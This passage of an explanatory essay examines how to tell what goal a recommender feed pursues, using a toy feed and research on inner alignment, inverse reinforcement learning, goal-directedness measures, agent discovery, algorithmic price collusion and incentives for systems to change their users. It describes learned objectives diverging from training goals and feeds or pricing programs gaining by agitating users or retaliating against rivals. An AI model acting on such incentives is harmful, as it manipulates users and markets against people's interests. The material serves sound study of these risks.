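We can test whether a system targets outrage by suppressing the outrage and seeing whether it comes back. Suppose staff override the toy feed for one day and show an agitated user a calm item, so that the user wakes up settled. Version B then shows a provocative item, and by the following day the user is agitated again. Under B, every user ends up agitated from either starting state, so B and its users together form an optimising system with agitation as its target. Under version A, the same user stays settled, because A shows settled users calm items. A prolongs outrage but doesn't restore it, much like another of Flint's examples, a satellite that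 stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

Systems can withstand different kinds of disturbance, and Flint treats this robustness as a matter of degree. Suppose users change so that calm items agitate them and provocative ones settle them. Version B would keep showing provocative items, and its users would calm down. A feed that kept learning from total clicks over many days could switch to calm items because they now lead to more clicks, which would bring the agitation back. That feed would be robust to changes in how users react as well as changes in their mood.

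The definition has some odd consequences. Suppose version A experiments by showing each user, on one day in ten, the item it would normally hold back. If nobody is agitated at the start, 10 per cent of users are agitated after one day, 18 per cent after two and about 24 per cent after three, and the share keeps rising towards 50 per cent. If everyone starts out agitated, the share falls towards 50 per cent. The crowd as a whole therefore qualifies as an optimising system that targets an even split, though nobody would call that the feed's purpose. Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, as a weak case. Passing the test shows that a result is stable, but people may still disagree about whether it is a goal.

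On a real feed, the answer could depend on what the experimenters disturb. To test the ranker and its users, they could fill some users' feeds with calm posts for two weeks, then restore normal ranking and watch whether outrage returns to its old level. To test the wider operation, they could leave a penalty on angry replies in place for months. Outrage might then return by another route, such as creators writing posts that angry people share instead of answering. Bier's remark that ragebait fell on X describes the suppression, but without measurements from the months that followed, it doesn't show whether outrage came back.

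Flint argues for examining the whole system because it may not divide neatly into a part that optimises and a part that gets optimised. A robot moving a vase does divide this way, and a small change to the robot's memory can change where it takes the vase. A tree doesn't, because its growth depends on the whole tree at once. X's ranking code is more like the robot, since editing one weight changes which posts rank highest. The habits of creators and users have no such setting, so if those habits bring outrage back, changing the weights may not be enough to stop it.

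### What a system is optimised for and what it optimises for

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for. None of the three tests makes this distinction. A designer or training process gives a system its purpose by searching for a version that does well by some standard. The system has a goal only if it runs its own search, looking through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it.

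Human designers optimised the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself optimises for nothing because it runs no search. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of plants, which follow rules selected by evolution without trying to achieve anything. Flint, however, counts a tree as an optimising system because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. They disagree about the tree because Flint defines optimisation by how a system behaves when disturbed, while Hubinger and colleagues define it by the system's internal process.

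By the standard of internal search, X's ranking code does optimise. Its objective, before later adjustments, is the weighted sum of predicted reactions, which doesn't include sessions, revenue or outrage. The neural network that supplies the predictions may not search at all. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers, which training optimises for low error, generally don't perform optimisation themselves.

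In the toy feed, what staff select for and what the code searches for can come apart completely:

| Version and the test it won | What staff selected for | What the code searches for |
|---|---|---|
| A, one-day click test | Clicks in one day | The item most likely to get a click today |
| A, user surveys | Items worth users' time | The item most likely to get a click today |
| B, two-week click test | Clicks over two weeks | Nothing |

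A system that was optimised for a result does not necessarily optimise for that result itself, because selection acts on what the system does under test conditions. Any mechanism that does well in the test can survive, whether it is a fixed rule, like version B's, or a search for something else that correlated with the result during the test.

Evolution is the best-known example of a search that produces something with aims of its own. It selected human beings for passing on their genes, but some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and it would do equally well in those mazes either way. If the doors are then blue and other objects are red, an agent that looks for red things will walk past the doors. AI researchers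 use the term "inner alignment" for the task of making the learned objective match the training objective.

Version A can go wrong in the same way. Suppose staff test it on settled users and keep it because their survey responses are positive. For those users, the item most likely to get a click is also the one they consider worth their time. If something outside the feed then makes a user agitated, Version A shows the provocative item, which the user is more likely to click but would rate as a waste of time.

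## Goals inferred from behaviour

An outsider who cannot read a feed's code or see its test records can still watch which posts it shows to whom. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that observing a system's behaviour can be enough to justify attributing a goal to it. An observer who takes his "intentional stance" treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett considered the attribution justified if this predicts the system's behaviour better than the other methods the observer could practically use. Stephen Stich recounts in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that Dennett thought some computers clearly qualify for such attributions, whether or not they can be conscious.

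An inferred objective is the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. Alexander applied much the same standard to the cancer hospital.

The stance helps more with some systems than with others. The rule "show a provocative item every day" already predicts everything that version B of the toy feed does, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. Nobody could write out a rule that predicts everything a real feed does, because it gets new users and posts every minute. But the hypothesis that it favours posts likely to draw replies might predict how it will rank new posts.

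### Many rewards fit the same choices

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy that earns a high total reward, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes methods for doing this and identifies their main difficulty, that many rewards fit any given policy. A reward of zero for every action always fits, because it makes every policy equally good.

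Suppose a toy feed shows everyone provocative items. That policy is best whether the reward is clicks over ten days, the number of agitated users or the number of provocative items shown. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the margin is a convention for breaking ties, not evidence about the feed.

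Watching a system for longer is usually not enough to identify its reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that a learning method may settle on any reward that would have produced the same data, and notes that several such rewards usually remain even with unlimited data. For example, if a feed maximises long-run clicks, its reward could be changed to add one point whenever a user becomes agitated and subtract one whenever an agitated user settles. These changes cancel out over time, so the best policy stays the same, although the new reward appears to place a value on agitation.

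Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish two causes. Rewards may differ only in how they are written down, as when a click counts for 100 points instead of one. Or they may express different preferences that happen to lead to the same actions in the one environment the observer has seen. Amin and Singh remove the second kind by observing the same agent in several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), found that two environments are typically enough if they differ suitably in the effects of actions or in how much the agent discounts the future.

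### Unknown competence

These methods assume that the observer knows how well the system pursues its reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. An explanation fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

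Any reward can then explain any policy, given a suitable planner. Version A of the toy feed shows calm items to settled users and provocative items to agitated ones. The following explanations all fit:

- The reward is zero, and the planner ignores rewards and follows version A's rule.
- The reward is one point for showing whichever item version A shows, and the planner picks the item with the highest reward.
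- The reward is minus one point for showing that item, and the planner picks the item with the lowest reward.

People usually reject explanations of behaviour that seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this intuition by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest program that describes it. By this measure, contrived explanations are among the simplest, because each needs only the policy and a few extra instructions. An account of what a person really wants, with a realistic list of biases, takes a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner (the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour) also adds very little length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their results hold for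 any reasonable language.

Alexander's hospital raises the same problem, because its cure rate alone is consistent both with trying to cure every patient and with aiming to cure only two-thirds of them. Alexander could rule out the two-thirds aim only because he already knew something about hospitals' competence and what their staff care about. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some assumption of this kind has to come from outside the observations.

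A feed's goals are easier to infer than a person's because engineers can read part of the planner. X's code sorts posts by score and keeps the top of the list, so nobody has to consider whether it is trying to minimise the score and failing. Mistaking a goal for its opposite also does less harm with a feed. An assistant that acts on the reverse of what a person wants harms that person, but an observer of a feed mostly wants to predict it, and "maximising the score" predicts the same behaviour as "trying to minimise the score and failing".

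Competence matters for predicting what happens when staff improve the system. Suppose a feed keeps showing items that users rate badly. If it is optimising for good ratings but predicts them poorly, a better prediction model should raise the ratings. If it is optimising for clicks, a better model should raise clicks and may lower the ratings further.

### Scoring how goal-directed a policy is

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer which goal a system has from its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness.

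Consider only agitated users of the toy feed, and a feed that shows them the provocative item 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a decision and a utility function, which says how good each outcome would be. Here the decision is which item to show, and the utility is 1 for a click today and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is 0.8 for the provocative item and 0.3 for the calm one.
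2. Work out how a system with this goal would behave at every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could reach, take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. For a single decision, these policies have the form: probability of an item = exp(β × its expected utility) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all items. When β is zero, the policy is a coin toss. A large positive β means it nearly always picks the better item, and a large negative β means it nearly always picks the worse one.
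3. Find the β that best predicts what the feed does. Here β is about 2.77, which gives the provocative item a probability of 0.8.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a coin toss from the accuracy of this prediction.

In symbols, for one decision with n options:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the option chosen) − ln(1/n)]

The average log probability under the best prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for a coin toss. The feed's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse that runs towards cheese 80 per cent of the time gets the same score.

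The score measures evidence. Each choice the observer sees adds 0.19 on average to the log odds favouring the goal over a coin toss. After twenty choices the total is about 3.85, so the observations are typically around 47 times as likely under the goal as under the coin toss.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is never below zero, which is the score of a policy that chooses completely at random. For a single decision among n options, it is never above ln n, which is 0.69 for two items. A feed choosing between two items reaches this maximum if it always shows the provocative one. A system choosing one post out of 300 for the top of the screen could score up to ln 300 = 5.7, simply because more evidence is possible when there are more options. For several decisions, MEG adds up the evidence from each.

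They also prove that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. The toy feed scores zero for tomorrow's weather. If both items drain the phone's battery equally, the feed also scores zero for battery level, even though it drains the battery every day.

### What the number leaves out

Replacing the utility U with aU + b, where a is any number except zero, does not change the MEG score. This is sensible when a click counts for 100 points instead of one, because the best-fitting β shrinks by a factor of 100 and the predictions stay the same.

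Because a can be negative, a feed gets the same score for a goal and for its opposite. In the example, the feed scores 0.19 for clicks, for users' ratings (which it mostly makes worse), and for making users agitated. The choice has only two options, so all utilities that distinguish them are rescaled versions of one another. The score shows that the feed's choices are not random, but not which goal they serve.

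MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction, giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. The feed would then score −0.19 for ratings, but still 0.19 for clicks and for agitation.

Looking at more situations helps. Suppose half of the users are settled and half agitated, and both versions of the toy feed follow their rules without exception. Their scores, in nats per decision, are:

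| | Today's clicks | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.69 | 0 |
| Version B | 0.17 | 0.69, by making them as low as possible |

Version A now looks like a system that pursues today's clicks, while version B looks more like one that works against its users' ratings. But these scores hold only for that mixture of users. After one day of version B, everyone is agitated, and its score for today's clicks rises from 0.17 to 0.69 although its rule has not changed. If version A starts with only settled users, they stay settled, and it scores 0.69 for both clicks and ratings. Each version of the feed therefore produces a population in which its possible goals are hard to tell apart.

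MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on circumstances among the limits of their method. They add that two very similar policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations.

An easy goal also gets a lower score. In one grid world experiment, an agent had to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. When the target was one square long, the best policy scored 37.8 for reaching it. When the target was two to four squares long, the best policies scored between 16.8 and 21.4, because more policies would have succeeded anyway. A feed would also score low for a vague objective such as "some engagement", because almost any ordering of posts gets some.

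If the observer has no particular goal in mind, MEG can search a class of utilities for the one that scores highest. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for someone who suspects that a recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but does not know in which direction. The observer still has to choose which variables the goals can refer to. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions, so if the observer allows such goals, the goal of showing what the feed already shows will always get the top score. The method also requires running other policies in the same environment, which outsiders cannot do on a commercial platform.

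### Is there a fact about what a system's goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes the fit between a system and the model someone has chosen for it.

Adding a detail to a goal always produces another goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both. For example, a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. Similarly, a feed that favours replies may be favouring all replies, angry replies or replies that keep people from closing the app.

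Experiments can separate many of these, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece or delaying the meal. The possible details are endless, so some will always be untested. But a coarse description can be true without the finer ones. "The feed favours posts likely to draw replies" can be correct, and useful for prediction, before anyone knows which replies matter.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about interacting agents is harder to answer. They put two mice in a grid, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The diagram of causes then contains a loop, and a method built for one decision-maker in a passive environment no longer applies. Game theory can handle this, but only with extra assumptions, such as whether the mice compete or cooperate, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The toy feed avoids the difficulty because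 its users react in a fixed way. On a real feed, creators change what they post in response to the ranking, so an observer would have to predict their responses to say how a feed with a given goal would behave. That makes the goal difficult to measure, but it doesn't show that the feed has no goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a maze without cheese, in which a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about behave identically. MEG gives both mice a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so every behaviour counts as equally directed at cheese. A better reading is that the maze provides no evidence either way, and that testing whether the mouse is looking for cheese requires a maze that contains some.

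Examining a system's internals might avoid these choices. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish policies optimised for a random reward from policies picked at random, and these worked in small artificial environments. They then trained some copies of the language model Llama 2 on feedback about every word fragment and others on feedback about only one or ten, treating the sparser feedback as a rough equivalent of pursuing a more distant reward. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell these copies apart, even on a second set of mathematics problems.

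In reply, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could identify a network's task from its parameters alone. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different sets of parameters can implement the same goal. The result is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera than it seems, because their language-model classifier used activity rather than raw parameters and was not meant to identify a particular goal.

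In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett had already considered whether being a believer depends on the observer. He imagines Martians who can predict human beings by physics alone and never think of them as having beliefs. He argues that they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance reveals. The same can be said of a feed. An observer chooses the decision, the utility and the group of users, but anyone who then does the calculation correctly gets 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions, so the remaining disagreement is partly about the word "objective".

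### Three candidate goals for the toy feed

An observer who cannot see inside a toy feed might consider three goals for it: today's clicks, clicks over the next ten days, and users' ratings. If nobody leaves the app, they predict the following:

| Candidate goal | Shows a settled user | Shows an agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Today's clicks | Calm item | Provocative item |
| Clicks over ten days | Provocative item | Provocative item |
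| Users' ratings | Calm item | Calm item |

How the feed treats agitated users can show whether it is pursuing ratings, but not whether it is pursuing today's clicks or ten-day clicks. How it treats settled users distinguishes those two goals, but not today's clicks from ratings. The observer therefore needs to see how the feed treats users in both moods, and may never get the chance. A feed that pursues ten-day clicks makes every settled user agitated within a day. A feed that pursues today's clicks and starts with settled users never makes anyone agitated, so it looks exactly like one that pursues ratings.

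The observer can create the missing cases by overriding the feed for a day, as in the test of Flint's definition. After one forced provocative item, a feed that optimises for ratings will return to calm items, while feeds that optimise for today's clicks or ten-day clicks will keep showing provocative ones. After one forced calm item, a feed that optimises for today's clicks will keep showing calm items, but one that optimises for ten-day clicks will not.

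Suppose the feed shows provocative items in both moods. This behaviour fits the goal of maximising ten-day clicks, the goal of keeping users agitated, and a fixed rule like version B's. All three lead to the same item in every situation that can arise, so to tell them apart, the observer has to change how the items affect people.

### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any engineer could, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

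The main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse heads right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, it will head left. If they instead make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, it will also learn to set off to the left. The mouse's policy responds to both changes, so it passes the test.

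The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants by making its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, and then changing the ice again. A mouse that cares about position only as a way to get cheese will no longer respond to the change. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure of changing one causal link at a time, cutting others, and recording which changes alter the policy.

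Applied to the toy feed, the test might reverse the effect of the items on mood, so that calm items leave users agitated and provocative items leave them settled. The chances of a click in each mood stay the same. Once the feed has had time to adapt, the three explanations for showing everyone provocative items predict different things:

| Explanation | Shows a settled user after the reversal | Shows an agitated user after the reversal |
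|---|---|---|
| It pursues clicks over ten days | Calm item | Provocative item |
| It pursues agitated users | Calm item | Calm item |
| It follows a fixed rule | Provocative item | Provocative item |

A feed that optimises for clicks over ten days will now alternate between provocative and calm items. A settled user clicks with probability 0.5 and wakes up agitated, then clicks with probability 0.8 and wakes up settled. This averages 0.65 clicks a day, compared with 0.4 for showing only provocative items and 0.3 for showing only calm ones.

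Nobody can reverse how real people react to posts. A platform could test such a reversal on simulated users, but the result would depend on how closely they resembled real people.

### Adapting by retraining

Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as part of it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat connected to a heater that somebody has altered to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent. For the same reason, a policy that has stopped learning usually does not count as an agent, but the training process that produced it does.

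X's downloadable model, which no longer trains, is like the thermostat. If people began reacting to posts differently, it would keep predicting the old reactions unless changes in users' recorded histories altered its inputs. The production model would learn the new reactions from its logs, and the ranking would change with it. Version B of the toy feed does not retrain and would never change by itself, but the staff adopted it because it won a two-week trial. If provocative items stopped bringing in extra clicks and the staff repeated the trial, they would replace it. Version B therefore passes the test for a goal only when its staff are counted as part of the system.

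How quickly a system adapts is a clue to which part of it is responsible for the change. Retraining can take effect within minutes, while an A/B test may run for days or weeks. If a ranking shifts within an hour of a change in people's reactions, retraining is probably the cause. If it shifts only when a new version goes live, the goal is more likely to be reflected in the metric staff use to choose between versions.

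A system can also fail to adapt for lack of information. Suppose the probability that settled users click on provocative items suddenly rises to 0.9. Version A would get more clicks by switching to those items, and retraining would make it switch if it had the data. But it shows settled users only calm items, so its logs contain no sign of the change. Showing them a provocative item on one day in ten would soon provide the missing data. Kenton and colleagues therefore require that a system be able to learn about a change before anyone concludes from its failure to adapt that it lacks the objective in question. Feeds often cannot meet this condition for posts they never show.

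Retraining can also carry information indirectly. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to have recommenders maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than the user's actual clicks, to remove any incentive to change the user. But if engineers build the model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the recommendations, so the system still adapts to its own influence on people.

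Like MEG, the test has the weakness that its answer depends on which variables the model includes. If a company's feed ultimately serves revenue, but the analyst models clicks and not revenue, the test will label clicks as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this and describe the choice of variables as a frame for modelling the system. Their proof that the test finds the right answer also assumes that agents always respond optimally, which real feeds do only approximately.

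### Pricing algorithms that retaliate

Economists have intervened in a similar way on pricing algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated markets in which every seller let a Q-learning program set its prices. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices that all the sellers had charged in the previous round, and revised the table after every round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

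After a very large number of rounds, the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. There were at least two possible explanations: they might have learned that undercutting a rival lowers a seller's profits later, or they might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. To distinguish between these, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier high prices over the next few rounds. This retaliation generally made the first cut unprofitable. Programs that had simply failed to learn about undercutting would not be expected to respond this way.

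A forced price cut is closer to overriding the toy feed for a day than to Kenton and colleagues' test. It shows what the programs' existing policies do in an unusual situation, without changing the consequences of their prices. Calvano and colleagues also trained programs that gave less weight to future profits. These programs earned less extra profit, as one would expect if the threat of later retaliation was holding prices up.

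Later work has made it harder to infer collusion from high prices alone. Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), studied programs that traded stored electricity and argued that apparent collusion can result from too little exploration. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved that prices can approach the monopoly level even if neither seller's algorithm contains a threat to punish the other. In their model, one seller adopts a standard learning algorithm, and the other then sets its prices to earn as much as possible against it.

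In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers and found that the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes to their wording substantially affected how high the prices went.

Whether such systems "collude" depends partly on the meaning of the word. Competition law generally requires an agreement between sellers, and Calvano and colleagues' programs had no means of making one. Economists often use the word for sellers keeping prices high by punishing cuts, and the programs did this. It would still be a mistake to conclude that either program was pursuing the sellers' joint profit, since each one's table contained estimates of only its own seller's profit. If a rival could not retaliate and the programs had time to learn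 this, a program pursuing its own seller's profit would undercut the rival, while one pursuing joint profit would keep its price high.

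## Incentives to change the user

The pricing programs earned more because their prices affected what their rivals charged next. A feed can gain from its effect on users in much the same way. In the toy feed, showing settled users provocative items reduces clicks on the first day but adds a net 2.6 clicks per user over ten days.

This gain creates an incentive, meaning that a certain behaviour would raise the system's measured performance. The incentive depends on how users react and what the company measures. It therefore exists for any feed that serves these users and is judged on ten-day clicks, even version A, which leaves settled users alone. To say that a feed also has the goal of agitating people, an observer needs evidence that the gain has shaped what the feed does.

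A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by modelling its users more accurately, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's incoming data caused by the system's own behaviour. The shift may alter what existing users click on, or it may alter who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. Such shifts aren't always harmful. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, as its designers intend.

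### A path through the user

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to look for such incentives before anyone trains a system. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Some points in the diagram are decisions, some are outcomes that count as reward, and the rest are other facts about the world. Two days of the toy feed, with clicks as the reward, contain these paths:

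- item shown today → click today
- item shown today → user's mood tomorrow → click tomorrow

An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence something as a means to reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. The second path above runs through the user's mood, so the feed may have an incentive to influence that mood. If only today's click counts, tomorrow's mood doesn't affect the reward, so the feed has no incentive to influence it. The feed also has no incentive to drain the phone's battery, even if it reliably does so, as long as the battery level doesn't affect clicks.

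A path shows that an incentive is possible, and the numbers determine whether there is one. The exact definition compares two expected rewards under an optimal policy:

expected reward ≠ expected reward if X took the value it would have had under another decision

Here X is the variable in question, everything else stays as it was, and the inequality must hold for every optimal policy. For a settled user and two days of clicks, if the feed will follow version A's rule tomorrow, the best choice today is the provocative item, which earns 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 expected clicks. If the user saw that item but was tomorrow in the mood that a calm item would have produced, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The two totals differ, so the feed has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood. If agitated users clicked provocative items with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, the path would still exist,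 but the user's mood would not affect the total.

The same kind of path matters for intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it to obtain reward. Neither condition measures how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues add that the analyst must already know the causal relationships, and that it is hard to express relationships that change over time in the diagrams. This is a drawback for feeds, because their users and creators keep adapting.

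### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues separate three claims that people often run together:

- An incentive is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

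One example of a hidden incentive is a program's incentive to memorise the answers to its final test. Memorising them would improve its score, but engineers keep the answers out of the training data.

In the toy feed, the incentive to agitate settled users is present if the company counts clicks over ten days. It is hidden from version A, because retraining only improves that version's predictions of today's click. Training on ten-day totals would reveal the incentive to a feed, but the feed might never pursue it if it had too little data on provocative items. Pursuit is weaker evidence of a goal than it sounds, because a fixed rule can perform the rewarded behaviour by coincidence. Kenton and colleagues' test also requires that the policy would change if the behaviour stopped being rewarded.

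### Two small tests

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built two tests in which a learner could do well either in the intended way or by changing its own future data. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers every round and is penalised by the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and removes the first number's variance from the expected penalty in the next round.

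The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

In any round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating. But a learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the current round's reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect.

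Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many copies at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed, although the reward and the penalty were unchanged.

Selection favours cooperation. A copy that cooperates with probability p probably cooperated at about the same rate in the previous round, so its average reward is p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2, which rises with p. Each copy's own learning pushes it towards defection, but the selection step keeps the copies that cooperate most.

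Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms: the outer loop may reward results over a longer period, or it may pick up the correlation between what a learner does now and what it did last time. They isolated the first with a different outer loop that added up recent rewards, and cooperation then appeared only when the loop covered more than one round.

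To isolate the second, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, the method behind the pricing programs, to estimate the reward from each action. The learner ignored future rewards but still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A learner that mostly repeats its actions mainly receives −1/2 for repeated defection and 0 for repeated cooperation, so its estimate for cooperating can stay level with its estimate for defecting. The result is fragile, since ten of the full thirty runs failed and all thirty began with an artificial memory of having been punished for defecting. Without a start like this, Q-learning always learned to defect.

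Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. A learner that cooperates then passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though ten learners with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

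### Far-sighted results from myopic feeds

An A/B test can play the part of the outer loop. Suppose staff have several copies of version A, each trained to predict only today's click. By chance, some copies overrate provocative items and show them to settled users part of the time. All of them show provocative items to agitated users, and nobody leaves the app. Starting with a settled user, they collect:

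| Chance of showing a settled user a provocative item | Clicks on the first day | Clicks over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 7.6 |

Staff keep the copy with no error if they judge by one day's results, but the copy with the largest error if they judge by ten days' results. Every copy is myopic, yet the one kept after ten days behaves as if it had planned ten days ahead. The incentive to change the user did not affect any copy's training, but it did affect which copy was kept.

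Retraining makes it less likely that a test will select a model because its errors change users. If a copy of the model overestimates how often settled users click provocative items, it will show them those items, get few clicks, and should soon correct its estimate. On a platform that updates its models within minutes and runs tests for weeks, the error might disappear before anyone could select for it. But retraining does not alter the weights in a scoring formula. If a high weight on replies wins a long test because it changes users, it keeps that advantage until staff revise the weight.

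Context swapping would move users between versions of the system every day, so that a version that agitated them would not get all their later clicks. It would also hide delayed effects that staff have good reason to want. Pinterest's fresh content reduced engagement at first but later brought more people back, and it might look like a failure in such a test.

### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues' larger experiment simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks according to their current interests. Users then become more loyal to the service in proportion to their interest in the top article, and their interest in that type of article rises whether or not they liked it.

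The experiment trained 20 networks at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated this in 20 trials. Selection for accuracy every ten steps made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests shift sooner and further, and the mix of users change faster. Within a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the audience.

More accurate recommenders might change users more just because they show them the same favourite topics more often, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks at equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, the networks under selection caused more shift than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. Krueger and colleagues thought that only networks that performed fairly well could exploit the incentive. The experiment shows that selection can increase the change in users, though this held only when the types of user were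 about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. It cannot show that feeds change people, because its rules guarantee some change.

Context swapping did not work here. The copies of the environment had drifted apart, so moving a network to a new copy gave it users with different interests. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reran the simulation with 100 random starts and found that swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in users' interests. Later it made the networks more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

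### Simulated polarisation

The learners in these experiments were myopic or trained only to predict. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studied a Q-learning program that valued future clicks almost as much as immediate ones. The program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned one point per click.

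The program trained on five users. The "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking a post of either of the other two kinds. When left-wing users saw a right-wing post, their chance of clicking left-wing posts rose by a random factor, up to a ceiling of 0.75. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing users.

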